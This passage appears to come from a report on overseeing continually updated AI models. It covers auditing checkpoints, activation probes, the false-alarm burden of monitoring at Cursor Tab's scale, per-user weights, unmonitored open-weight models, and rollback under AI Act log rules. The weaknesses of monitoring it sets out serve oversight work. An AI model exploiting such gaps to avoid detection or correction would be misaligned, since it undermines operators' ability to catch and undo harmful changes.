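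An operator can audit a changing model by copying its current weights at regular intervals, running a fixed set of tests on the copy and then discarding it. Running the tests on the model in use could train it. The operator can also look for changes in the model's answers to real users, or use probes on its internal activations. Given Duan's results, the operator would have to refit the probes after large updates, which takes labelled examples and time.

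Monitoring can detect a problem only after it has appeared. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so a faulty version could answer about 33 million of them in two hours. At that volume, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would also produce about four million false alarms a day, far more than people could review.

Separate weights for each user would make auditing harder. An average over a million users would hardly change if one person's copy became dangerous, so the operator would have to test the copies individually or accept that it will miss some dangerous ones. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't monitor it at all, because other people run it on their own computers.

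Detection also helps only if the operator can undo the change. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but a persistent update can influence a model for much longer. An operator that deletes the older logs and checkpoints before noticing the problem may have to restore the original release and lose everything the model has learned since.
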